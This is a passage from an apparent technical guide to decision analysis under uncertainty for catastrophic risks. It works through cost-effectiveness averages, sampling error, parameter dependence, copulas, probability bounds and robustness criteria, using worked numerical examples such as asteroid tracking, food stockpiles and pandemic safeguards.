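| Dark comets | Triangular(0.5, 1, 2) × Uniform(0, 4) × 1/300,000 | 7.8 |
| Nuclear war | Triangular(0, 0.0001, 0.001) | 367 |

The bracketed numbers for a triangular distribution are its minimum, peak and maximum. For visible objects, the mean is (0.5 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 × 0.15 ÷ 300,000, or 0.58 in a million.

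Tracking costs $7.5 billion, which is $250 million a year for thirty years. It removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from visible objects and none of the risk from the others. The food costs $1,800 billion, enough to feed seven billion people for a year at 70 cents a day, and removes between 10% and 90% of the risk from each hazard. All these percentages have uniform distributions, so their mean is 50%. The costs are single numbers.

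Because Barrett treats the percentages as independent of the probabilities, the means multiply. With all three hazards in scope, in chances in a million per billion dollars:

tracking: 0.5 × 0.58 ÷ 7.5 = 0.039

food: 0.5 × (0.58 + 7.8 + 367) ÷ 1,800 = 0.104.

Without nuclear war, the figure for tracking stays the same and the figure for food collapses:

food: 0.5 × (0.58 + 7.8) ÷ 1,800 = 0.0023.

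These agree with Barrett's simulated means, which he rounds to one digit. He also reports how often each intervention came out best:

| Scope | Mean, tracking | Mean, food | Share best, tracking | Share best, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With nuclear war | 0.039 | 0.104 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Without nuclear war | 0.039 | 0.0023 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Food costs 240 times as much as tracking, so it is the better buy only if it removes more than 240 times as much risk. On average, it removes about 640 times as much when the analysis includes nuclear war but only about 14 times as much when it doesn't, which is why the ranking reverses. The stockpile and its price stay the same, and only the benefits counted change. Sampling can't reveal that an analyst has left out a hazard. Barrett notes that a stockpile could also help in a pandemic, which his model leaves out.

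Barrett also lists buying both as an option. More than 99% of the money would go to food, so the cost-effectiveness rounds to the same figure as for food alone.

The example also shows why a single run with best guesses is not enough. Suppose nuclear war is in scope and each parameter is set to the peak of its distribution if that is triangular, or the midpoint if it is uniform. Tracking then scores 0.033 and food 0.030, although food is best in 80% of the samples. The results differ because the distribution for nuclear war is skewed. Its peak is at 1 in 10,000, but only a tenth of its weight lies below that point, and its mean is nearly four times as high. A reader who thinks 1 in 10,000 belongs in the middle of the distribution should not accept the 80% figure.

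When nuclear war is left out, food scores higher than tracking only in the rare parameter sets where the risk from comets is near the top of its range and the effect of tracking is near the bottom. For example, if undiscovered visible objects pose a risk of 0.3 in a million and tracking removes 10% of it, tracking scores 0.004. If, in the same set, comets pose a risk of 17.5 in a million and food removes 80% of it, food scores about 0.008.

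The fixed costs may also be wrong. The $1,800 billion covers the food but not its storage. However, people could eat the food as it neared expiry, so much of the money would not be lost. If nuclear war is included, food still has the higher mean until its cost reaches about $4,800 billion.

### Two averages of a ratio

When the cost is uncertain as well, "average cost-effectiveness" can mean two different things. Suppose an intervention brings a benefit of 1, and its cost is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The *mean ratio* averages the results of the two cases:

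(1/1 + 1/9) ÷ 2 = 0.56.

The *ratio of means* divides the average benefit by the average cost:

1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

A rival intervention that delivers exactly 0.3 per unit of cost ranks lower by the mean ratio but higher by the ratio of means. The right average to use depends on how the decision maker will spend the money.

An intervention is *divisible* if the decision maker can buy any amount of it and the benefit is proportional to the amount bought. If the uncertain intervention is divisible, a budget of 9 buys 9 units of benefit at the low price and 1 unit at the high price. The mean is 5, compared with 2.7 for the rival, so the mean ratio ranks the two correctly, even if nobody knows the price until buying starts.

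Now suppose the uncertain intervention is a single project that is worthless unless finished, such as a vaccine factory. The decision maker commits to paying whatever it costs and spends any remaining money on the rival. The total benefit is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 at the low cost and 1 at the high cost. The mean, 2.2, is less than the 2.7 from spending everything on the rival, so the ratio of means ranks the two interventions correctly here.

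Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty*, favour the ratio of means for medical decisions. They argue that it follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, whereas the mean ratio is internally inconsistent and can recommend inefficient choices. The divisible case doesn't really contradict them. There the decision maker buys "9 worth of the intervention", whose cost is certain and whose mean benefit is 5, so the ratio of means is 5/9, or 0.56, the same as the mean ratio.

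Averaging ratios can give inconsistent results. If an intervention costs 1 and its benefit is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, the mean benefit per unit of cost is 1. But the mean cost per unit of benefit is 5.3, which seems to imply a benefit of only 0.19 per unit of cost. The ratio of means is 1 whether mean benefit is divided by mean cost or the reverse.

In his appendix, Barrett derives a formula for the value of research. He replaces the mean ratio with the ratio of means on the grounds that risk reductions and costs are uncorrelated, but a lack of correlation does not make the two equal. In the example with costs of 1 and 9, the benefit is constant and so uncorrelated with cost, yet the two averages differ almost threefold. The error does not affect his ranking of tracking and food, because both costs are fixed.

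The mean ratio also depends heavily on the parameter sets with the lowest costs. If a cost is uniformly distributed from zero upward, the mean ratio is infinite. In practice, a low price doesn't let anyone buy unlimited risk reduction. For example, if an intervention cuts laboratory accidents by 30%, buying nine times as much of it can't cut them by 270%. For the pandemic case with uniform distributions, the mean ratios are 1.39 for laboratory safety, 0.98 for surveillance and 0.37 for the vaccine reserve, and the corresponding ratios of means are 1.20, 0.91 and 0.32. The order is the same, so the analyst can report either. If the order differed, the analyst would need to know how the government intended to pay.

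### How much of the spread more samples can remove

A simulated mean is uncertain because the table has a limited number of rows. This uncertainty is called *simulation noise*, and its usual measure is the *standard error*. For a mean from *N* independent rows, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by √*N*, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

Adding rows does not reduce parameter uncertainty. In Barrett's example with nuclear war in scope, the cost-effectiveness of stockpiling food has a mean of 0.104 and a standard deviation of about 0.083. That spread reflects ignorance about nuclear war and about how well stockpiles work. With 10,000 independent rows, the standard error of the mean is about 0.0008, less than 1% of the mean. A million rows would reduce the standard error to 0.00008, but the standard deviation would still be about 0.083. An analyst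 who reported "0.104, give or take 0.0008" would be describing only the sampling error, and a reader could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about the stockpile's cost-effectiveness.

For a share best *s*, the standard error is

√(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *N*).

| Rows | Standard error if the share is 0.8 | Standard error if the share is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
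| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00003 |

The formula assumes independent rows, so it usually overstates the sampling error slightly for a large Latin hypercube sample. It shows that Barrett's 0.8 has little sampling error. His 0.001 rests on about ten rows out of 10,000 and could easily be a third too high or too low. With only 1,000 rows, there would be a 37% chance that food never won in any of them.

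### Parameter sets that are rare and severe

Missing a few rows matters little when they only decide a share of 0.001, but a great deal when they account for most of the risk. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10 in a million in 999 parameter sets out of 1,000. In the remaining set the danger is far greater, and the intervention lowers it by 100,000 in a million. The mean risk reduction is 110 in a million, and 91% of it comes from the rare set. An analyst who samples 1,000 independent rows has a 37% chance of missing the rare set, and would then estimate the benefit at 10 in a million, one-eleventh of the true mean. The analyst couldn't detect the error from the table, because every row would show the same reduction.

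Simple random sampling needs about 330,000 rows to bring the standard error down to 5% of the mean. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer. The analyst draws the severe set more often than its probability warrants, then corrects for this with weights. If half of the rows come from the severe set, each of those rows gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, and each ordinary row gets 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998. The weighted mean is still 110 in a million, but about 270 rows now give the same precision. The weights also apply to share best, so a win in a severe row counts about a thousandth as much as a win in an ordinary row.

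*Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* explains that such techniques lower the initial variance, but the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. They also require the analyst to know roughly where the severe parameter sets are. Latin hypercube sampling helps if severity depends on one parameter, because a sample of 10,000 contains exactly ten rows in which that parameter lies in its top thousandth. If severity instead requires three parameters to lie in their top tenths together, the method doesn't guarantee how many such rows the sample will contain. No sampling method can check the figure of 1 in 1,000, because it came from whoever set the distribution.

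### When the model itself is random

A fault tree gives an exact probability for each parameter set, so one calculation fills one cell of the table. In some epidemic simulations, however, people meet and infect each other at random, so two runs with identical parameters end with different numbers of deaths. Each cell then needs an average over many runs, and the wrong intervention may still have the best average in a row by chance.

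*Ranking and selection* studies how to divide simulation runs among options to pick the best one with a stated probability. Its classic methods assume that the simulation's inputs are known. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020) cites work from 2015 showing that these methods may fall short of the stated probability when the inputs are uncertain.

*Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (Fan, Hong and Zhang, 2019) presents two procedures for that situation. The analyst lists several input distributions that fit the data and sets the smallest difference worth detecting. Both procedures compare the options' mean results, each under the distribution least favourable to it, and look for the best. This worst-case rule is only one of the available robustness criteria. In the simpler procedure, the analyst estimates from a few trial runs how noisy the results are, then uses a formula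 to find how many more runs are needed. Halving the smallest difference worth detecting requires about four times as many runs.

Fan and colleagues also show which comparisons can be skipped. Ten options and ten distributions make 100 pairs, and a cautious analyst would guard against error in 99 comparisons. They prove that 18 are enough for the simpler procedure, because the analyst doesn't need to know exactly which distribution is worst for an option that will lose anyway. In their tests, guarding against error in the longer list of comparisons took roughly 50 to 90% more runs.

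They also tested the approach on a queue in which the manager has to choose the number of servers without knowing how service times are distributed. In the most variable version, with 50 observed service times, a manager who knew the true distribution would have had costs about 7% lower than one using their method. With 500 observations, the gap was a little over 1%. The target for simulation accuracy was the same in both cases, so the extra data closed most of the gap. The common practice of using only the best-fitting distribution cost about 5% more than their method with 50 observations, and no detectable amount more with 500. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the true family of distributions was always among the candidates. Experts who set ranges for a pandemic or a nuclear war can't be sure that the ones they consider include the true one.

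Fan and colleagues keep simulating until they can guarantee a level of accuracy. If each run takes hours, the analyst may have to work with a fixed number of runs instead. *New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection* (2024) develops ways to divide those runs among the cells to minimise the chance of a wrong choice.

Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, start from a finite list of parameter sets, each with its own probability, and compare all the options under each set. They look for the option with the highest "preference probability", which is the total probability of the sets in which that option is best. Picking the wrong winner for one set need not change which option comes out ahead overall, so their algorithms concentrate simulation runs on the combinations of option and parameter set where a mistake would matter. Parameter uncertainty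 poses little danger to the choice when one option's preference probability is far ahead, but when several are close, collecting data on the inputs may do more good than choosing now.

For many catastrophes, no more data can be collected. *Nonparametric Robust Comparison of Solutions under Input Uncertainty* (Gonzalez-Hodar, Milz and Song, 2025) presents a procedure for this situation that returns a set of options instead of a single winner. The set consists of the options that cannot be distinguished from the best using the existing data, and it contains the true best option with a probability that the user specifies. The procedure needs a sample of real observations, so it cannot run on expert judgement alone, but the practice of reporting a set is easier to adopt. If two interventions swap ranks whenever a range shifts slightly, an analyst with 10,000 sampled parameter sets can report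 both as candidates and rule out, for instance, the vaccine reserve.

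## Parameters that depend on each other

The basic sampling procedure draws each parameter independently, but parameters are often related. If experts have underestimated how often one safeguard fails, they have probably underestimated the failure rates of similar safeguards too. This matters a great deal for catastrophes, which usually require several things to go wrong together. When failures tend to coincide, multiplying their individual probabilities underestimates the chance that they all occur.

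### Shared causes and shared ignorance

In a *common-cause failure*, a single event makes several things fail. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of an engine burst whose debris disables several parts of an aircraft. Fires, floods and faulty manufacture can do the same. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) notes that in engineering practice such failures often outweigh random hardware faults. In the pandemic case, a political crisis that disables both safeguards is a common cause. The conditional figure of 0.05 for the international response should already allow for it, but an expert who overlooks the condition will give a figure that is too low.

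The other kind of dependence comes from ignorance. Engineers usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from experience with all similar pumps. If the estimate is too low, it is too low for every such pump in the plant, even if the pumps break down for separate reasons. Apostolakis and Kaplan described this in 1981, and nuclear engineers call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. The correlation would disappear if someone discovered the true failure rate, whereas a common cause of failure would remain. The NRC warns that allowing for one does not allow for the other, and wants both in the model.

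### A third safeguard or fewer initiating events

Suppose that two similar safeguards stand between an initiating event and a catastrophe. They share a failure probability, which is either 0.001 or 0.199 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.1. Whichever value is true, the safeguards fail independently of each other. The chance that both fail is

(0.001² + 0.199²) ÷ 2 = 0.0198.

An analyst who assumed independence and used the mean would get 0.1² = 0.01, about half the correct value. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the result should be 0.01 + 0.0098 = 0.0198. The analyst's figure omits the variance, so the error grows as the range for the shared parameter widens.

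The NRC illustrates the rule with the probability that two valves both fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015, so treating the two probabilities as independent gives a mean of 2.25 in a million for both failing. Including the shared uncertainty raises the mean to 6 in a million, 2.7 times as high. The variance is about fifty times as high, so ignoring the correlation also makes the result look far more certain than it is.

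Suppose the government can afford one of two interventions that cost the same. It can add a third safeguard of the same kind or cut initiating events by 85%.

| Assumption | Two safeguards fail | Three safeguards fail | Risk removed by third safeguard | Risk removed by cutting initiating events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each at 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 90% | 85% |
| Shared value of 0.001 or 0.199 | 0.0198 | 0.0039 | 80% | 85% |

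Cutting initiating events moves from second place to first. A third safeguard adds little if safeguards of this kind work well, because the first two have already removed nearly all the risk. More protection is needed if they work poorly, but then the third works poorly too.

Linking the safeguards does not change share best. The third safeguard removes 99.9% of the risk when its failure probability is 0.001 and 80.1% when it is 0.199, so it wins in half of the parameter sets with or without the link. But when the safeguards are linked, it wins only in the sets with almost no risk left to remove.

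A third safeguard that differed from the first two, with a failure probability independent of theirs and averaging 0.1, would still remove 90% of the remaining risk. Even if it failed 19% of the time, it would reduce the risk slightly more than another copy of the first two.

A common cause can make the third safeguard less useful still. Suppose each safeguard is known to fail with probability 0.1, but part of this comes from a crisis that disables every safeguard of the kind and accompanies 1.2% of initiating events. Without the crisis, each fails independently with probability 0.089. Two safeguards then fail together with probability

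0.012 + 0.988 × 0.089² = 0.0198,

the same as before. All three fail with probability 0.0127, so the third safeguard removes only 36% of the risk. However many more the government adds, the probability cannot fall below 0.012. The chance of one failure and the chance of two together are the same in both examples, yet the third safeguard removes 80% in one and 36% in the other. An analyst who knows only how pairs behave cannot work out which applies.

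### Putting the shared cause in the model

When the analyst can name the cause, the simplest remedy is to add it to the fault tree:

1. List events that could disable more than one safeguard.
2. Divide each safeguard's failures into those due to a listed cause and those due to anything else.
3. Give each cause its own probability, and place the same event under every safeguard it affects.
4. Compute the probability of catastrophe with the cause present and with it absent, and weight the two results by the probability of each.

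The division in the second step keeps the analyst from counting the crisis twice, once by itself and once inside each safeguard's 0.1. The fourth step keeps the analyst from treating the crisis as if it struck each safeguard separately.

A common cause can make a system less tolerant of failures without destroying any of its components. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives the example of a star sensor that normally works as long as at least two of its four components do. A common-cause factor with a probability of 0.13 raises that requirement to three. In the pandemic case, a crisis might similarly leave hospitals open but with no spare capacity.

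This remedy handles extremes well if the list is good, because the list includes the worst combinations. Anything missing from the list is treated as independent. The xSAP software makes the same assumption about every fault the user has not attached to a common cause. An intervention can also act on a shared cause, but the analyst can see the value of that intervention only if the cause is in the tree.

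### Drawing the shared parameter once

The NRC's remedy for shared ignorance adds one step, in which the analyst groups the probabilities that come from the same data. In each row of the sample, the computer draws one value for the group and uses it for every event in it. In the example, a row has either 0.001 for all three safeguards or 0.199 for all three.

This assumes perfect dependence within a group and none between groups. Extreme values within a group always coincide, so the mean probability that both safeguards fail is the highest the individual distributions allow. If one safeguard's failure probability were instead 0.001 whenever the other's was 0.199, the mean would be only 0.0002. Perfect dependence is reasonable for identical pumps but pessimistic for two health agencies that are only similar.

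Analysts have to group dependent parameters early in the analysis. Models of nuclear plants contain so many combinations of failures that analysts discard the rarest, for example those below one in a billion per year. The NRC points out that a combination can fall below the cut-off simply because the analyst multiplied the parameters' means as if the parameters were independent. A discarded combination stays out of the results even if the analyst later samples the shared parameter correctly.

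Murray and colleagues use one expert's estimates for each simulated case. This has a similar effect, because a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But it does not by itself link the parameters within that expert's own distributions, even though an expert who underestimates attackers at one step may underestimate them at the next for the same reason.

### Rank correlations, and costs that move with effects

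Two different parameters may be related, and analysts often express this with a *rank correlation*. They replace each value with its position in the sorted list of that parameter's values, then compute the correlation of the positions. A result of +1 means the two parameters rise in exactly the same order, −1 means one always falls as the other rises, and 0 means there is no overall tendency either way.

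Iman and Conover published a way to impose rank correlations on a sample in 1982:

1. Draw a column of values for each parameter in the usual way.
2. Make a second table of the same size, filled with normally distributed random numbers that have the desired correlations.
3. Rearrange each parameter's column so that its values are in the same order as the numbers in the matching column of the second table.

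Only the pairing of the values changes, so each parameter keeps its distribution and a Latin hypercube sample still has exactly one value in every interval. The correlations must be compatible with each other. If A rises closely with B, and B with C, then A cannot fall sharply as C rises.

The four sampled rows for laboratory safety contained effects of 15, 25, 35 and 45% and costs of $150, $200, $300 and $350 million. Pairing low effects with low costs gives a mean ratio of risk reduction to cost of 1.18 chances in a million per million dollars. Pairing low effects with high costs gives 1.50, and the original pairing gave 1.30.

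There are reasons to expect either pattern. A larger laboratory programme costs more and achieves more. A badly managed one may cost more and achieve less. The next table gives results for the full uniform ranges in the pandemic case, with each intervention's cost and effect related in the way stated and the three interventions independent of each other:

| Relation between cost and effect | Range for laboratory safety | Mean ratio, laboratory safety | Mean ratio, surveillance | Share best, laboratory safety |
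|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise together exactly | 1.00 to 1.25 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.25 to 5 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| One rises as the other falls | 0.25 to 5 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

In the first row, laboratory safety ranks highest in every parameter set because surveillance never exceeds 0.94. Treating the parameters as independent had allowed combinations of strong effects with very low prices, and of weak effects with very high prices. This relation rules out those combinations, which caused much of the apparent uncertainty about the ranking.

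The ratio of means for laboratory safety is 1.20 in all three rows because it uses only the average effect and the average cost. An analyst whose problem calls for this ratio can therefore ignore the dependence between effect and cost when comparing expected results, but that dependence still affects the spread and the share best.

If an intervention's effect depends on the size of the risk, multiplying the average effect by the average risk can give the wrong answer. Suppose the chance of a release is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and an intervention prevents 80% of releases if the chance is 0.02 but only 20% if it is 0.18. The average effect is 50% and the average chance of a release is 0.10, so drawing the two values independently would give a mean reduction of 0.05. The correct figure is (0.016 + 0.036) ÷ 2 = 0.026. The effect could easily vary with the risk in this way if the countries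 with the most dangerous laboratories were also the worst at enforcing safety rules.

### Copulas and the tails

Many patterns of dependence can have the same rank correlation. A *copula* specifies the whole pattern as a joint distribution of the parameters' percentiles, separate from each parameter's own distribution. The computer draws a set of percentiles from the copula, perhaps the 80th for one parameter and the 93rd for another, and looks up each parameter's value at its percentile.

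Analysts often use the *Gaussian copula*. They draw correlated, normally distributed numbers, turn each into a percentile and continue as above. Iman and Conover's method gives almost the same pattern of dependence when its second table is normal. In this pattern, very extreme values of different parameters seldom coincide unless the correlation is close to 1.

A simple alternative to the Gaussian copula gives both parameters the same percentile half of the time and draws them independently otherwise. Its rank correlation is 0.5. If the first parameter is in its top thousandth, the second is too with a probability of about 50%, compared with about 6% for a Gaussian copula with the same rank correlation. If nearly all of a model's risk comes from parameter sets where both values are that high, its mean risk will be about eight times as high with this copula as with the Gaussian. A *t copula*,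 which makes joint extremes more common than the Gaussian does, can give results in between.

There is rarely enough data to tell which copula is right in the tails. A thousand past observations would include only about one in the top thousandth, and catastrophe models seldom have that many. The choice therefore depends on a judgement about why the parameters are related. If the same hidden condition could push both to their limits, such as a type of virus that makes both testing and vaccines ineffective, the Gaussian copula probably understates the chance that both are extreme at once.

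### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* represents dependence with a graph. Each node is an event or an uncertain quantity, with a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that have arrows pointing to it. In the pandemic case, arrows could run from "political crisis" to both "local containment fails" and "international response fails". The analyst would then need the probability of a political crisis and each safeguard's chance of failure with and without a crisis.

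An uncertain parameter can also be a node. If a node for the quality of the safeguards has two states, with failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.199, the network reproduces the example of shared ignorance. It can also be used to update the probabilities after a failure. If one safeguard fails, the probability that the worse value is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.995, and the probability that the next safeguard fails rises from 0.1 to 0.198.

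Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, favour such networks for multi-stage cyberattacks, where later stages depend on the success of earlier ones. They observe that simpler models of cyber risk often treat these variables as independent or only weakly correlated. They also note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. A yes-or-no event with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

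Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. If no arrow joins the two safeguards, the network treats them as independent once the state of the crisis is known. If a node has only the states "crisis" and "no crisis", the tables average over mild and severe crises, which may hide the case in which everything fails. Being unsure whether an arrow belongs in the network means being unsure about the causal structure.

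### When nothing is known about the dependence

If two events have probabilities *a* and *b*, and nothing at all is known about how they are related, the chance that both occur lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The upper bound holds because two events cannot occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs. The lower bound holds because two events whose probabilities add up to more than 1 must sometimes occur together. If two events each have probability 0.1, the probability that both occur is between 0 and 0.1. Assuming independence gives 0.01, which could be ten times too low.

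An OR gate is less sensitive to dependence. The chance that at least one of the events occurs lies between max(*a*, *b*) and min(1, *a* + *b*), here 0.1 to 0.2. Dependence therefore usually matters less among the routes into a catastrophe than among the safeguards that must all fail before it happens.

Partial knowledge of the dependence can narrow the range. Ferson and colleagues suggest that an analyst may know only its *sign*, for example because two components share a manufacturer and a repair history. If one failure can only make the other more likely, the chance that both fail is between *ab* and min(*a*, *b*), or 0.01 to 0.1 in the example.

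*Probability bounds analysis* applies this reasoning to a whole model. It represents an uncertain parameter with a *probability box*, or p-box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution the analyst is willing to consider. For any value, the curves give the lowest and highest probability that the parameter lies below it. For instance, the chance that a failure probability is below 0.01 might be between 40% and 70%. The analyst carries both curves through the tree, allowing for every possible copula wherever the dependence is unknown. The resulting bounds contain the right answer as long as the inputs and the tree are right.

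Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, applied these methods to a well-known fault tree for a pressure tank. In one version, every component's failure probability was a narrow interval. In another, they gave the relays p-boxes and asked how likely the tank was to meet a requirement that its failure probability be at most 100 in a million.

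| Assumption about the events | Failure probability (in a million), interval version | Probability of meeting the requirement, p-box version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 29.5 to 40.5 | 0.969 to 1 |
| Partly known dependence | 29.5 to 65.5 | 0.88 to 1 |
| Unknown dependence | 25.0 to 190.5 | 0 to 1 |

The last row shows that, without assumptions about dependence, the analyst cannot tell whether the tank will almost certainly pass or almost certainly fail. The method is equally unhelpful for choosing between a third safeguard and fewer initiating events, because without such assumptions the safeguard could remove anywhere from none to all of the risk. If the analyst knows that earlier failures cannot make the third safeguard less likely to fail, the range is 0 to 90%, which still includes the 85% reduction from fewer initiating events.

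Some of the width is avoidable. Interventions A and B from the earlier example cost the same and cut the risk by 30% and 25%. If the two safeguards fail together with a probability between 0 and 0.1 per initiating event, A reduces that probability by between 0 and 0.03, and B by between 0 and 0.025. These intervals overlap almost completely, but A is better whenever the probability of joint failure is above zero. The analyst should therefore compute bounds on the *difference* between two interventions, for the same reason that interventions compared by sampling should be evaluated on the same draws.

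The way an equation is written can also widen the bounds. The chance that at least one of two independent events happens can be written as *a* + *b* − *ab* or as 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If each probability lies between 0.2 and 0.4, applying interval arithmetic to the first form step by step gives 0.24 to 0.76, because each bound uses the low values of *a* and *b* in one term and their high values in the other. The second form, which Ferson and colleagues recommend, gives the correct range of 0.36 to 0.64.

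Two quantities can depend on each other even when each is known only as an interval. Ferson and Kreinovich, in *Modeling correlation and dependence among intervals*, define dependence as any restriction on which values can occur together. If laboratory safety could not be more than 30% effective for less than $200 million, its highest possible cost-effectiveness would fall from 5 to 3. Engineers may be able to defend such a restriction even if they could not justify any particular correlation.

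### Asking experts about dependence

Few people have a reliable sense of what a correlation of 0.4 means, and for events the term is also ambiguous. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22 and a correlation of 0.2. One standard formula gives a 0.101 chance that both occur, and another gives 0.0695. Under the ordinary definition, the correlation between these two events must lie between −0.339 and 0.831, so an expert who answered "0.9" would be describing something impossible. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues replace impossible answers with the nearest Fréchet bound. This keeps the arithmetic valid, but the analyst should still ask the expert what they meant.

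It is better to begin with causes. The analyst can ask each expert to name anything that would make both safeguards fail, or that would make both estimates too low. A named cause can go into the tree, and an estimate that relies on the same study as another can go into its group. The remaining dependence calls for conditional questions:

- *For events:* "Suppose local containment has failed. How likely is it that the international response fails too?"
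- *For parameters:* "Suppose the programme costs more than your middle estimate. How likely is it that its effect is also above your middle estimate?"
- *For tails:* "Suppose the cost is in the top 5% of your range. How likely is it that the effect is in its top 5%?"

An answer of 50% to the second question suggests that the two parameters are unrelated. An answer of 70% corresponds to a correlation of 0.59 in a Gaussian copula, which implies an answer of about 30% to the third question. If the expert answers 60% to the third question instead, the Gaussian copula is wrong for this pair, and the analyst should try one with stronger dependence in the tails.

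The answers also have to fit the experts' other estimates. If one event has a probability of 10% and the other 2%, the second cannot have a 50% chance of occurring given the first. The probability of both occurring would then be 5%, which is higher than the second event's overall probability of 2%. The highest consistent answer is 20%. Asking experts for the probability of each event given the other can uncover such contradictions.

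### Rerunning the ranking

Even careful questions usually leave several dependence assumptions standing. The practical test is to rank the interventions under each of them. Here are the results for the third safeguard, with each safeguard failing 10% of the time on average in every row:

| Dependence between the safeguards | Two fail together | Risk removed by third safeguard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
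| None | 0.0100 | 90% | Third safeguard |
| Shared parameter | 0.0198 | 80% | Fewer initiating events |
| Common cause in 1.2% of initiating events | 0.0198 | 36% | Fewer initiating events |
| All fail together or not at all | 0.1000 | 0% | Fewer initiating events |

Varying the correlation within a single copula can miss part of the range of possible results. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues found that the bounds for unknown dependence were wider than the range they obtained by varying the strength of a Gaussian copula, because the bounds also cover other copulas. A useful set of reruns therefore includes independence, a single draw shared within each group of related parameters, any common cause that the experts named, and a copula in which extremes occur together. The analyst should use the same underlying random numbers for every rerun where possible.

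The NRC suggests that when parameters are based on the same data, checking whether their correlation matters may take as much work as including it. The reruns are more useful when the dependence is a matter of opinion. If the same intervention comes out best in every rerun, experts' disagreement about the dependence doesn't affect the decision.

If the best intervention depends on how the parameters are related, the analyst can look for the point at which the choice changes. Suppose nobody knows whether the three safeguards share a failure probability or have separate ones, each equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.199. The third safeguard removes more risk than cutting initiating events if the chance that they share one is below 34%, and less if it is above. Engineers who could not have chosen a copula may well be able to judge whether that chance is above or below 34% after comparing the designs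 and counting the parts the safeguards have in common.

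## Choosing a robustness criterion

When one intervention gives the largest risk reduction in every parameter set, the analyst can recommend it without further argument. More often, different interventions are best in different sets. The analyst then needs a criterion that reduces each intervention's results to a single number, and reasonable criteria can rank the same interventions differently.

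### Six criteria and one table

Suppose four interventions cost the same, so the analyst can rank them by risk reduction alone. Each of four parameter sets has a weight of one quarter. The figures are invented and give risk reductions in chances per million.

| Intervention | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

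Let *r*(*i*, *s*) be the risk reduction from intervention *i* in set *s*, and let *w*(*s*) be the weight of that set. The weights add up to 1. Six criteria are in common use:

- *Expected value:* the sum of *w*(*s*) × *r*(*i*, *s*) over all sets. The highest sum wins.
- *Share best:* the total weight of the sets in which *r*(*i*, *s*) is larger than any other intervention's result. The highest share wins.
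- *Worst case*, or *maximin:* the smallest *r*(*i*, *s*) in any set. The highest of these minimums wins.
- *Minimax regret:* an intervention's *regret* in a set is the best available result there minus its own, or max over *j* of *r*(*j*, *s*) − *r*(*i*, *s*). The analyst finds each intervention's largest regret, and the smallest of these wins.
- *Satisficing:* the total weight of the sets in which *r*(*i*, *s*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the lowest acceptable result. The highest share wins.
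- *Mean of the worst tail:* the average of *r*(*i*, *s*) over the intervention's worst sets, up to a chosen fraction of the total weight. The highest average wins.

With a threshold of 5 and a tail made up of the worst half, the results are as follows:

| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8 | 3 | 7.25 | 6.75 | A |
| Share best | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | D |
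| Worst case | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | B |
| Largest regret | 9 | 27 | 7 | 30 | C |
| Share reaching 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | D |
| Mean of worst half | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | D |

Every intervention ranks first on at least one criterion. C is not the best intervention in any set, but it ranks first on regret because it trails the best one by only 7 in every set (A in set 1 and D in the others).

The results of two of the criteria depend on a number that someone has to choose. If the satisficing threshold is 3 instead of 5, B ranks first, and if it is 25, only A ever reaches it. The mean of the worst tail ranks B first for tails up to 37.5% of the weight, D from there to about 94%, and A beyond that.

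Share best is weak in a different way because it doesn't account for how much better the best intervention is than the others. If A removed 3,000 in a million in set 1 instead of 30, D would still have the highest share. The share also depends on how the analyst divides up the options. Three slightly different versions of D, each a little better than the others in one set, would each have a share of 0.25 and tie with A.

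Only the worst case and minimax regret use no weights. Share best and satisficing use probabilities implicitly, because they count rows and the number of rows of each kind depends on the distributions the analyst sampled from. In a large random sample, an intervention's score under worst case or minimax regret comes from a single row. As the analyst adds rows, the worst result can only fall and the largest regret can only rise, so neither stabilizes until the sample has reached the extremes of the ranges.

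### Worst risk reduction or worst remaining risk

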